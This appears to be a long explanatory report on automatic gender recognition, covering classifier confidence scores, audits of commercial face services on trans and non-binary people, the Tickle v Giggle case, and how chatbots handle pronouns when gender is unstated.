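Training also determines which features a modern neural network computes in the third step. Nobody chooses them, so it can be hard to find out which ones matter. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) cites an experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues in which the eyes, cheeks and lips mattered most and hair length did not. Make-up could explain part of that result. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite other research in which hairstyle was crucial, even in systems meant to analyse only the face. Hairstyle and make-up are forms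 of gender expression, and a person can change them quickly without changing gender.

The score comes from a short calculation. A typical classifier computes one total for "female", f, and another for "male", m, and converts them like this:

score for "female" = e^f / (e^f + e^m)

The score for "male" is 1 minus the score for "female". If f is 5 points higher than m, "female" scores 0.993. If f and m are equal, each label scores 0.5. The higher score is therefore never below 0.5, even if the face resembles nothing in the training set.

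In the commercial services that Scheuerman and colleagues studied, the gender returned never scored below 0.5. For a picture of a young woman standing next to a statue, Clarifai's service gave "female" 0.500002 and "male" 0.49997. An app that uses only the label would treat this near-tie like any other "female" result.

### Where the labels come from

Training labels usually record perceived gender, the gender an observer attributes to someone. In one paper that Keyes quotes, the researchers labelled the faces themselves. In another, a team discussing its software's mistakes suspected that a person the software had tagged as female was "a man in a wig". If that person was a trans woman, the researchers mistook a correct answer for an error.

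Other AI systems now do some of the labelling. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a project that needed gender labels for people in a huge collection of captioned web images. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, sorted 3 million image regions into "male", "female", "unclear" and "mixed". All three gave the same label for about 73% of the regions. The project then used labels of this kind to train its own classifier.

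The team chose models with different training data to make shared faults less likely. But all the models relied only on how a person looked, so their agreement is evidence about appearance. The team accurately describes its categories as "perceived binary gender" and says that they do not cover non-binary people.

Few earlier researchers were so open. In 2018 Keyes examined 58 papers on face recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. About half developed methods for recognising gender, and the rest used gender only to test a more general method. The table shows how many of the 58 papers relied on each part of the traditional model, explicitly or implicitly.

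| Assumption about gender | Papers focused on gender | Other papers | All 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are two genders | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Gender cannot change | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Gender is physiological | 82.1% | 40.0% | 60.3% |

The figure for papers that treated gender as binary is the most reliable, because a reader can check which labels a paper used. Whether a paper treated gender as unchangeable is more a matter of interpretation. Keyes's evidence includes a paper that listed gender alongside age and race as "biological traits", which suggests that view but does not state that gender never changes. Papers not counted in a category rarely offered an alternative. Most did not discuss the point, and some tied gender to lipstick or beards instead of bone structure.

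Keyes also found 12 HCI papers, all from 2014 or later, that used AGR, mostly to study social networks. None described the software's model of gender or mentioned its limits.

### What a high score means

A high confidence score means that a face closely fits the examples with one label and not those with the other. Researchers can easily mistake this for evidence that the label is correct. One of the 12 HCI papers reported its software's average confidence for gender, 95.22%, as a sign of reliability. But software that confidently mislabelled every face would also have a high average.

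Checking the software's labels requires outside information. Another of the HCI papers compared the labels given to Twitter profile pictures with words in the users' own descriptions, such as "mother" or "guy". The label matched the word for 82% of the 2,433 users who had used a female word and 86% of the 2,033 who had used a male one. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because the profile picture showed somebody else.

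Two systems from the same company can also give the same picture very different scores. For one picture, Amazon's face classifier gave the label "female" a score of 0.992, while its general image-labelling tool gave the same label only 0.612. Clarifai's classifier mislabelled a woman who had a ponytail and a leather jacket, and gave the wrong label a score of 0.951.

A confidence score that is accurate on average can still mislead for a small group. Suppose software gives each of 10,000 faces a score of 0.99 and labels 9,900 of them correctly. The score then matches the software's accuracy across the whole set. But if the set includes only 100 trans and non-binary people, and all 100 errors concern them, the software mislabels every one of them despite the score of 0.99.

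In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this problem. They tested Amazon's and Clarifai's services on 200 photographs of people with Down syndrome and 200 of other people. Both services correctly labelled 85% of the males with Down syndrome as male, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) of the other males.

Amazon's guidance recommended trusting only confidence scores of 99% or more in sensitive uses. At that threshold, its service correctly labelled 66 of the 100 males with Down syndrome and 90 of the 100 others. About 5% of the males with Down syndrome still got the wrong label, so roughly one in 14 of the labels that met the threshold for this group was wrong. The threshold removed some errors but left far more of the males with Down syndrome than of the others without a usable answer.

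All the males with Down syndrome whom the services mislabelled were children or teenagers, so age differences may explain part of the gap. The tests are also several years old, since the work first appeared at a 2023 conference.

### Gender Shades

A classifier can be accurate on average while performing poorly for a large part of the population. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, showed this with official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries to balance the numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that each service mislabelled.

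| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as the share of a service's labels that were wrong, but its totals add up only if the figures are shares of each group of people.)

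Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the politicians but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. This disparity was about as wide among the South African politicians alone, so differences between countries' official photographs cannot explain it.

A shortage of darker-skinned women in training data is a plausible cause. They made up only 4.4% of the people in a face dataset that the US government used for testing. But none of the three companies had disclosed its training data, so the study could not confirm this.

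Buolamwini and Gebru assigned each politician's gender from names, titles and appearance. They therefore measured how often the services disagreed with human observers, and the study could not show how well the services worked for trans people.

### The 2019 audit with trans and non-binary people

Scheuerman and colleagues used Instagram hashtags as gender labels that people had chosen for themselves. They collected 350 photographs for each of seven hashtags: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. Each of the 2,450 photographs was clear, had no obvious filter, and showed one person with at least three-quarters of the face visible, so the software was tested under good conditions.

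They then ran the photographs through four services that classified gender. For each hashtag, they calculated the true positive rate, the share of people whom a classifier labels correctly. They counted "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and "male" as correct for #man and #transman.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
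| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

Every service did worse on both trans hashtags than on #woman and #man. With 350 photographs, the margin of error for the #transman figures is about 5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gap of more than 20. Microsoft's service labelled one trans man as female even though he had a beard and was holding up a syringe, apparently of testosterone.

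For #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, every service's rate of correct classification was 0%. Scheuerman and colleagues did not need a test to establish this, because the services could return only two labels, both wrong for these people.

Rates like these can have little effect on an overall figure. For example, a system with the average error rates might label 10,000 people, of whom 100 are trans men or women. The calculation treats everyone in the #woman and #man photographs as cis.

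| Group | People | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cis women | 4,950 | 1.7% | 84 |
| Cis men | 4,950 | 2.4% | 119 |
| Trans women | 50 | 12.7% | 6 |
| Trans men | 50 | 29.5% | 15 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2.2% | 224 |

The company could truthfully advertise the system as 98% accurate. About 203 of the 224 errors would fall on cis people, because there are so many more of them. But a trans person would be ten times as likely to get the wrong label (21% against 2%). If half of the 100 trans people were non-binary, about 61 of the 100 would be wrongly labelled, thirty times the rate for cis people.

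By the same numbers, the bathroom cameras that engineers had proposed would wrongly stop more cis people than trans people, but an individual trans person would be far more likely than a cis person to be wrongly stopped.

Hashtags are better evidence of gender than an observer's guess, but they are not exact. Many of the posts had two or more of the hashtags. A trans man may tag a photograph #man, and someone who uses #transman may also be non-binary, so "male" might be the wrong label for them.

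People who use a hashtag may also differ from those who don't. A trans man whom strangers always recognise as a man may see no reason to tag a photograph #transman. If so, the services would probably have labelled more than 70.5% of trans men in general correctly. But people had chosen which photographs to post, and the researchers had removed the unclear ones, so a system using a shop camera could do worse.

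### Voices and names

Software can also infer gender from a voice by comparing features such as pitch with those of labelled recordings. Testosterone usually deepens a trans man's voice, but oestrogen does not raise a trans woman's. Voice software may therefore misgender trans women more often than trans men, the reverse of the pattern for faces. This is a prediction from physiology, not a measured error rate, and an average error rate for mostly cis speakers would not show whether it was right.

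Software that infers gender from a first name looks up how many women and men in a database have that name and returns the more common gender. If 80% of the people called Robin in the database are women, it labels every Robin a woman with a score of 0.8. Even if the database matches the population, the label is wrong for one Robin in five. The score describes the name and contains no information about the particular person.

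Strauss, Borges and colleagues (2020), in *Nonbinary Systems*, reviewed studies of gender equity in planetary science and found that most assigned people a gender by first name, using either the researchers' own impressions or software. When a name was ambiguous, some researchers looked for a photograph or an article that used a pronoun, but most excluded the person. Some software also discards names that are missing from its American or European database, which removes many people for reasons unrelated to gender.

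These methods either mislabel non-binary people or drop them from the study. Strauss and colleagues report that in staff surveys at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 1.1% of respondents in 2018 and 0.5% in 2020 said they were neither male nor female. At those rates, a two-label method would mislabel or drop 50 to 110 non-binary people in a workforce of 10,000, however good its database.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

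The figures from 2018 and 2019 describe software that companies have since changed or, in the case of Microsoft and IBM, withdrawn. Vision-language models now do much of the work that once required a dedicated gender classifier. Because these models accept questions in ordinary language, the user decides which answers to allow.

Newer models are very accurate on standard datasets. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), researchers trained simple classifiers on the numbers that several such models compute from a face. Most classifiers matched about 99.9% of the gender labels in the AgeDB dataset, so those numbers contain nearly all the information needed to reproduce the labels. The test does not establish whether the models would do equally well for people whose gender differs from the one observers see.

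A harder test uses what people say about themselves. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to this use of their pictures and stated their own pronouns. The researchers tested two widely used models, CLIP and BLIP-2.

CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers and does the same for several descriptions, such as "a photo of a woman". It returns the description whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Xiang and colleagues included descriptions that did not specify a gender. CLIP returned one of these for 69% of people who used "he" but 38% of those who used "she". The researchers interpret this as treating men as the default. CLIP also often misgendered people whose hair did not fit gender stereotypes, such as men with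 long hair.

The researchers asked BLIP-2, which generates written answers, why the person in each picture was likeable, without mentioning gender. They then compared the pronouns in its answers with those the people pictured had given. Its error rate was five times as high for people who used "she" as for those who used "he". A company whose software describes customers in sentences may therefore be using automatic gender recognition without having asked for it.

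CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. Still, these results show that switching to vision-language models does not by itself remove the reliance on hair and other conventions.

Allowing a third answer may not change much either. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model InternVL2-8B labelled the gender of more than 5.6 million people in AI-generated pictures. When the researchers added "nonbinary" to the possible answers, the model chose it 332 times, or about once in 17,000. Nobody can say how many of those labels were right, because the people were not real and had no gender identity. But designers should not expect a classifier with a "non-binary" option to find non-binary people, who have no particular appearance in common.

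Researchers often discard the uncertain cases. *Beyond Content* (2025) used three vision-language models to label people in generated pictures as "male", "female" or "neither". Pictures for which no two models gave the same answer were also counted as "neither", and the researchers left that whole group out of their percentages. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) describes another method that drops every picture whose gender score from CLIP is below 90%. Discarding uncertain cases may be reasonable for invented people, who have only a perceived gender. With photographs of real people, it would make the results look cleaner by removing anyone whose appearance was ambiguous.

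Other researchers deliberately force models to answer. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), they showed four models pictures of faceless figures in 15 occupations and asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" A human checker had removed any pictures with visible signs of gender. No answer can be right, so a consistent preference for one must come from the model's associations with the occupation or the setting. A designer who requires "male" or "female" for every picture will collect guesses like these along with better-founded answers.

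None of these tests reports an error rate for trans or non-binary people. No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to report one, although such a test may exist. The gap that Scheuerman and colleagues found in 2019 could have narrowed or widened since then.

The dataset from Xiang and colleagues comes closest to making such a test possible. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, participants could choose "she", "he", "they", "ze" or "none of the above", but its benchmark tables compare only "she" and "he". The counts in those tables imply that people who chose neither account for at least 79 of the 10,941 times a person appears in the photographs. At about six photographs each, that could be as few as 13 people, which is too few for a reliable error rate.

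Researchers cannot use the dataset to measure how well a model works for trans men and women, because it does not record who is trans. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because they considered gender identity too sensitive to publish beside someone's photograph. To measure these errors, researchers would need to recruit trans and non-binary volunteers specifically, and could protect them by publishing the error rates without the pictures.

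## Whether to abandon, repair or keep automatic gender recognition

Better software and more varied training pictures could reduce many of the errors in automatic gender recognition (AGR), but critics disagree about whether that would be enough. Some object to assigning people a gender from outside at all, while others have tried to repair the software. People who study discrimination also have reasons to keep some form of AGR.

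### The objection in principle

The objection that follows from Keyes's critique has four steps:

1. A person's gender is something that person knows and can state. Nobody can read it from the body.
2. AGR assigns a gender from outward traces, such as a face, without asking.
3. The software therefore has no access to the thing it is supposed to recognise. When a label is right, it is right because the person happens to look the way others expect.
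4. More accurate software would produce more labels that happen to be right, but it would still bypass the only person entitled to decide. Greater accuracy does not remove the fault.

The first step claims that a person's own understanding settles what their gender is, and that outward signs cannot reveal it. Quaresmini and Zanotti make the first claim when they say that someone who perceives herself as a woman is a woman. The second claim is too strong if taken literally. Voters are the authority on which party they prefer, yet a pollster who knows their age and neighbourhood can often guess it. Similarly, most people dress and groom themselves in ways that others associate with their gender, which is why the services tested in 2019 classified about 98% of the #woman and #man photographs correctly. A more defensible claim is that no outward sign is reliable enough to overrule what a person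 says.

The fourth step also needs a moral premise, that assigning someone a gender without asking wrongs them even when the label is correct. But people routinely do this to one another, as when a waiter calls a customer "madam". Defenders of the objection can reply that a customer can correct a waiter, whereas camera software may repeat the same mistake in every shop that uses it without the customer ever finding out. That is a good argument against most existing systems, but it depends on how companies build and use the software, and they could change some of that.

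The argument also assumes that the software is meant to detect gender identity. Someone who thinks it should detect sex will reject the first step and judge the software by its accuracy. They still have reason for caution, because a face is only indirect evidence of sex and the training labels mostly record how people looked to an observer. If the software is meant to detect perceived gender, the argument does not apply to the label, because an observer's impression is by definition someone else's view of the person. It applies only when a company treats that impression as the person's gender.

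The same label can be right or wrong depending on the target:

| Target | Trans woman whom strangers see as a woman, labelled "female" | Trans woman whom strangers see as a man, labelled "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | Right | Wrong |
| Sex recorded at birth | Wrong | Right |
| Perceived gender | Right | Right |

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the developer says whether the tool classifies gender identity or sex. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that companies typically publish nothing to clarify this.

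### Interviews with 13 trans people

Researchers had been developing automatic gender recognition since at least the early 1990s, mostly without consulting trans people. *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) reported interviews with 13 trans people. Three were technology developers or researchers, whom the team included in case technical expertise led to different attitudes. Eight described themselves as non-binary, genderqueer, bigender or gender non-conforming.

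The phone interviews lasted about 85 minutes on average. The researchers described possible uses of AGR in marketing, security and robotics, choosing examples that were not overtly good or bad. They asked participants to imagine future encounters in which the software got their gender right or wrong.

Participants' attitudes to automatic gender recognition were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as gender, and they worried about privacy and the harm of being misgendered. Many already found it tiring to have strangers judge their gender. One described wearing longer clothes or leaning forward to hide their chest. Three said strangers had never gendered them correctly.

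Several participants valued the internet because it gave them more control over how others saw them. One man angled his jaw in photographs to look more masculine. Software that classified his pictures could take away some of this control. But he might welcome a private tool that predicted how strangers would see a photograph because, unlike with a camera in a shop, he could choose whether to use it and could ignore the result.

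Most of the evidence on harm concerns misgendering by people. Hamidi and colleagues cite a survey of trans Americans in which 41% of all respondents had attempted suicide, compared with 56% of those regularly misgendered at work. This is a correlation, and other mistreatment at the same workplaces could explain part of it. The survey also does not show how much harm an occasional mistake by a machine would do.

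Thirteen interviews can reveal what people object to, but not how common each objection is. If one trans person in five holds a certain view, a random sample of 13 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.95

For a view that only one in 20 holds, the chance is about 49%, so the study could easily have missed a small minority who would welcome AGR. The sample also wasn't random. The researchers recruited through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers in trans community centres, which would tend to reach people with ties to other trans people. The interviews are good evidence that designers should expect serious objections, but a larger survey would be needed to show how many people share them.

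### Adding a non-binary category

If the main fault of AGR is that it offers only two labels, an obvious repair is to add a third. Wu, Protopapas and colleagues tried this in *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020). They first trained a neural network to label faces as male or female, using a standard collection of photographs from websites such as Flickr. It correctly labelled 94.4% of the test pictures from that collection, but only 51.7% of the pictures in a new set that included non-binary people.

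The researchers then gathered about 2,000 pictures of 67 people from a Wikipedia list of public figures with non-binary genders. They combined these with pictures from a second, racially balanced collection of 168 people. In one version, they kept the parts of the network already trained to process faces and trained a new final layer to choose between three labels. This scored 88.1%, and a combination of models reached 90.4%.

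Much of the improvement came from allowing a third answer. Non-binary people appeared in 510 of the 1,260 pictures in the later test, so a classifier with two labels could not have scored more than 60%, even if it had labelled the other 750 correctly. The 51.7% came from a larger test set, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

The new score may also overstate how well the network would classify people it wasn't trained on. There were about 30 pictures of each non-binary person, and Wu and colleagues describe how they split the images between training and testing, but not how they split the people. If the same people appeared in both sets, the network could have scored well by learning the faces of those 67 people. The three people shown as examples are all drag performers, so the network may also have learned to associate stage make-up with being non-binary.

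Even a network that avoided these problems would make many mistakes in a population where few people are non-binary. A city camera might photograph 10,000 people, 50 of them non-binary. If the software correctly labelled 90% of the non-binary people and mislabelled 5% of everyone else as non-binary, it would give that label to 45 non-binary people and about 498 others, so only one in 12 of its "non-binary" labels would be right. The correct labels are risky too, because they could reveal something a person had not told anyone.

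More varied training pictures might still reduce errors for trans men and women, whose faces are rare in most collections. But according to Hamidi and colleagues, the researchers who built the first face dataset of trans people took the images from trans people's own videos without their knowledge or consent. Paying volunteers would solve that problem, but it would not answer the objection in principle, because the software would still assign people a gender without asking them.

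### Letting people correct the label

Wu and colleagues also point out that AGR usually gives people no way to correct a mistake. Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting users replace the label the software offers, much as a person who is misgendered can object and the other person can apologise and use the right word. They accept that this may make the system seem less autonomous, but think the gain in fairness is worth it.

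This repair answers more of Keyes's objection than a third category does, because the person decides the final label. A trans man whom the software labels "female" can change the label to "male", and the company then has an accurate record. However, Quaresmini and Zanotti's proposal leaves out people who reject all the available categories. A button that removes the label without replacing it would serve these people better than a longer list of categories.

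People can correct only the labels they know about. Hamidi and colleagues describe advertising screens that analysed the faces of passers-by, who found out only when one malfunctioned. A correction button on such a screen would not help someone walking past, and pressing it in public could reveal that they were trans.

The people whom AGR already serves worst would also have to do most of the work of correcting labels. At the error rates from the 2019 audit, trans men and women would have to correct the software about ten times as often as cis people, and non-binary people would have to correct it every time if its only labels were male and female. Asking everyone instead of guessing avoids this. A screen with room for a correction button also has room for the question, so guessing saves most users one tap but leaves the rest to correct its mistakes.

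### Berlin's ticket discount

In March 2019, ticket machines in Berlin used a camera to identify women and give them a discount. Letting riders correct the software's guess would have made the camera pointless, because anyone could have claimed the cheaper fare by changing "male" to "female", just as they could with a button. Without that option, a woman whom the software took for a man had to pay the full price.

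According to VentureBeat, the discount marked International Women's Day, and Keyes considered how such systems could harm trans people and others who do not fit strict definitions of male and female. At the average error rates from the 2019 audit, software would refuse the discount to women in the #transwoman photographs more than seven times as often as to women in the #woman photographs. The Berlin machines may have used different software, so their error rates could have been higher or lower.

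A woman refused by the system would also have learned, in public, that it had not classified her as a woman. A button would have avoided this with few drawbacks, so abandoning AGR is the best choice in cases like this.

### Tickle v Giggle

Giggle for Girls, an Australian social media app for women, had a stronger reason to check its users. Its founder, Sall Grover, wanted to give women a refuge from online harassment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024) records that soon after its test release in February 2020, the app received more than 5,000 applications from people Grover judged from their selfies to be men. Some may have been trans women.

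The company then added software from the firm Kairos. New users had to upload a selfie, and the app admitted them if the software classified the face as female. Anyone it rejected could try again. Grover said she had selected an accuracy level of 94% to avoid turning away women with poor photographs while still stopping most men. Accuracy is normally measured in testing rather than chosen by the customer, so the 94% was probably a minimum confidence score.

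Grover, her mother and a friend also looked through the selfies of people the software had admitted, and blocked those they thought were men. Grover believed the software detected biological sex. According to a blog post she wrote, the company had decided by mid-2020 not to admit any trans women.

Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman whose birth certificate records her sex as female, joined in February 2021. The court's findings let us separate the software's result from the decisions people made.

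| When | What happened | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The app admitted Tickle after the software assessed her selfie | Software |
| Probably September 2021 | A reviewer looked at the selfie, thought it showed a man and blocked her | A person, probably Grover |
| From October 2021 | Grover looked at the selfie after Tickle asked for help, and did not restore her access | Grover |

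The software's label was therefore right if judged by gender identity, but wrong by Grover's standard. Tickle's complaint was about what people did after the software assigned the label.

In August 2024 the trial judge found that Giggle and Grover had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by requiring users to look like cis women, and awarded her A$10,000. The judge rejected Tickle's claim of direct discrimination because Tickle had not shown that Grover knew she was trans.

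In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed that part of the decision on 15 May. They found that excluding Tickle and refusing to readmit her were both direct discrimination, and raised the damages to A$20,000. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act defines gender identity to include appearance and mannerisms as well as identity, so it was enough that Grover had excluded Tickle because of her gender-related appearance. Justice Perry added that people usually judge gender by impression. If the law required knowledge, trans people might have to reveal their history to be protected, and anyone who denied that trans women were women could escape liability.

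Giggle and Grover argued that the court should compare Tickle with a cis man, whom they would also have excluded. The judges compared her with a cis woman instead. Giggle also relied on a rule permitting special measures to achieve equality between men and women, but the court held that this rule is no defence to discrimination based on gender identity.

The ruling became final on 10 September 2026, when the High Court refused permission for a further appeal. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), which expresses disappointment at the refusal, quotes the High Court's view that there was "no reason to doubt" the lower court's reading of the special measures rule.

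None of this makes AGR unlawful in Australia. The Federal Court of Australia stressed in its summary that it had interpreted one form of discrimination under one Act, and that nobody had argued that any of the Act's general exemptions applied. But a company that used software to exclude people might not be legally safer. If discrimination by appearance requires no knowledge of a person's identity, arguing that the software could not detect who was trans may not help the company. No judge in this case had to decide that question, because the software had not excluded Tickle.

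The case also shows why a right to correct a label needs more than a contact address. The app's contact form did not work for blocked users, and Grover said her team routinely deleted emails because so many were abusive. When Grover reviewed Tickle's case, she looked at the same selfie and relied on her own impression of it. A useful correction process has to consider new evidence, starting with what the person says.

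Abandoning AGR would make it easier for men to join an app like this. At the error rate for the #man photographs in 2019, software would have let in only about 120 of 5,000 men at the first attempt. Some of the others could have got in by trying again or uploading someone else's picture. An app that admits people by self-identification could instead limit new accounts and remove users who harass others. This would let in more men at first, but users would be excluded for their conduct rather than their appearance. An app that admits people by sex would still need better evidence of sex than a selfie.

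### Studying discrimination

Justice Perry's point about impressions is also the best argument for keeping some record of perceived gender. An employer who rejects applicants because they look like women is reacting to their appearance, whatever the applicants' own gender. To measure this, a researcher needs to know what gender others perceived the applicants to be. Researchers who audit software for bias also need to sort people into groups. Buolamwini and Gebru had to decide which politicians in their dataset were women before they could show that face classifiers performed poorly on darker-skinned women.

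In these studies the label describes a group and does not determine how anyone treats the individual. An error therefore does less harm to the person, but it can still distort the result. If a company refuses 30% of women and 20% of men, the true gap is 10 percentage points. With equal numbers of women and men, and software that mislabels a share *e* of each group at random, an audit will find

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2*e*)

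An error rate of 10% would reduce the gap to 8 points, still large enough to notice. But software errors are rarely random, and errors linked to appearance can reverse the result. For example, suppose a company assesses 1,000 women and 1,000 men. It refuses 20% of the men, 20% of the 900 women with long hair and 60% of the 100 women with short hair. The true refusal rates are 24% for women and 20% for men. If the software labels all the short-haired women "male", the audit will show rates of 20% for women and 23.6% for men, making men appear worse off.

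Auditors can often avoid inferring gender by using pictures or videos of people who have stated it. Meta's Casual Conversations, released in 2021, contains more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid participants who gave their own age and gender. Sony's FHIBE (2025), the dataset from Xiang and colleagues described in the previous section, includes the pronouns participants gave for themselves. An auditor can run a company's software on these datasets and compare its errors across groups.

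Such datasets suit tests of whether software works equally well for different people. They cannot show how a company treats its own customers, so the company has to ask them. A person's stated gender also doesn't show how others perceived them. An auditor of Giggle would have needed to know both that Tickle said she was a woman and that Grover took her for a man to see that the app was excluding women whom its reviewers took for men.

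Researchers can obtain both self-identified and perceived gender by asking volunteers for their gender and then asking several observers, separately, how they perceive each volunteer's gender. This takes more work than running a classifier, but it also shows how often observers disagree.

Researchers studying some material, such as a large archive of old films, cannot ask the people in it their gender, and hiring observers for every scene may cost too much. A classifier is then a reasonable way to estimate how often people whom viewers would see as women appear on screen. The researchers should have human observers check a sample that includes people with unconventional hair or clothing, and they should publish the error rates. They should call the result perceived gender and delete each person's label after calculating the totals.

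## Choosing pronouns, voices and images in AI output

A chatbot can assign someone a gender without analysing a face or a voice. For example, if a user asks for a note about a nurse called Sam, the chatbot might write "she" even though the user didn't specify Sam's gender. Software that generates speech or pictures can do the same when it gives a character a voice or draws a surgeon.

### Guessing, staying neutral or asking

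Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a short note praising Sam, the nurse who looked after the user's father, to a hospital manager. The user has not mentioned Sam's gender.

| Choice | What the chatbot writes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | "Sam was patient, and she explained everything." | Misgenders Sam if the guess is wrong |
| Use neutral wording | "Sam was patient and explained everything." | Can become awkward in a long text |
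| Ask | "Which pronouns does Sam use?" | Delays the note, and the user may not know |

A user might ask a chatbot to write a note about Sam, a nurse. If nine in ten nurses are women, "she" will usually be right, but all the errors will affect nurses who are men or non-binary. Neutral wording avoids these errors and is easy in a short English note. Asking for Sam's pronouns first is worth the delay when the text is long or the language makes neutral wording difficult. The chatbot can also write the neutral note at once and offer to add Sam's pronouns. If the user replies that Sam uses "he", the chatbot should use "he" from then on, including when the user asks for a shorter or funnier version.

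*They, Them, Theirs* (2021), which described software that rewrites "he" and "she" as singular "they", warned future developers against inferring pronouns that nobody had given. Language models, the software behind chatbots, have often done this. In *ProText* (2026), Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts, once as journalism and once as comedy. When a text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced "he" or "she". Their choices mostly followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. When the noun suggested neither, they chose "he" more often than "she".

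The models also guessed the gender of people writing about themselves. One writer was about to marry a woman called Kelsey, and in Gemini's comic version Kelsey was making "an honest man" of the writer.

Developers who need only a description of a person should not ask the model for a gender, because asking can prompt guesses it would otherwise avoid. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* asked models to describe what a faceless figure was doing, and most wrote about "the person" in essentially every case. When they had to choose "male" or "female", every model labelled the florists male at least 82% of the time, although 66% of American florists are women.

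### After someone has stated their pronouns

Neutral wording is a default for when information is missing. Once the chatbot has been told that Sam uses "he", continuing to write "they" disregards that. Kotek and colleagues note that people sometimes use neutral pronouns to slight trans people who have asked for "he" or "she".

In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) treat this as misgendering. They distinguish a "gender mistake", which contradicts information the system has about a person, from a "gender assumption", which assigns a gender when the system has no such information. A developer needs to count both, because a model that always writes "they" would make no assumptions but many mistakes.

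Kotek and colleagues accepted neutral pronouns in their scoring, but they found examples that support the objection. Gemini replaced "he" or "his" with "they" for a florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer. The researchers saw this only when the person's gender went against the stereotype for the job or the job had no strong stereotype. This use of neutral wording hides the people who would have contradicted the stereotype. Such cases were rare. Together with several other kinds of unplanned error, they affected 2.2% of the data.

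When a text used "he" or "she" for a person, the models misgendered that person less than 5% of the time. The models did worse with "they". In a text about a Mrs. Thompson who used "they", GPT-4o switched to "she" in its own sentence but kept "they" in a quotation from a colleague. Gemini sometimes read "they" as plural and described one journalist as several people.

Newer models are probably better at recognising a singular "they". Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people and more than 40 model configurations whether "they" in real Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or a particular one. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, and the majority vote of the human annotators was right 86.2% of the time. This tests how well a model understands pronouns in other people's writing, so a model could do well on it and still write "she" about Mrs.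 Thompson.

### Languages with grammatical gender

English makes neutral wording fairly easy. In "The vet said they don't work weekends", only the pronoun could reveal the vet's gender. German marks gender on the article, the noun and the pronoun, so a male vet is "der Tierarzt … er" and a female vet is "die Tierärztin … sie". Some German speakers use newer neutral forms, such as "dier Tierarzt\*in … xier", but these are not standard.

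A writer can sometimes rephrase the sentence to avoid specifying gender, as in the German "Sam arbeitet in der Tiermedizin" ("Sam works in veterinary medicine"). This becomes harder over several paragraphs, and a translator may not be free to change so much. *ConGA* (2026) tested two systems that translate English into Italian, where many nouns and adjectives also mark gender. When the English did not reveal someone's gender, both systems mostly chose masculine forms.

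Native speakers disagree about whether neutral forms sound acceptable. Sitaram and colleagues asked ten speakers of each language to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with Microsoft's advice on inclusive writing. Ratings averaged 4.7 for English and 4.8 for Welsh, but 3.7 and 3.8 for the two national versions of German, and 3.4 for Hebrew. Some German speakers supported the asterisk, while others objected that the main spelling authority had not accepted it. A Russian speaker said that using a plural pronoun for one person, as English does, sounded very unnatural.

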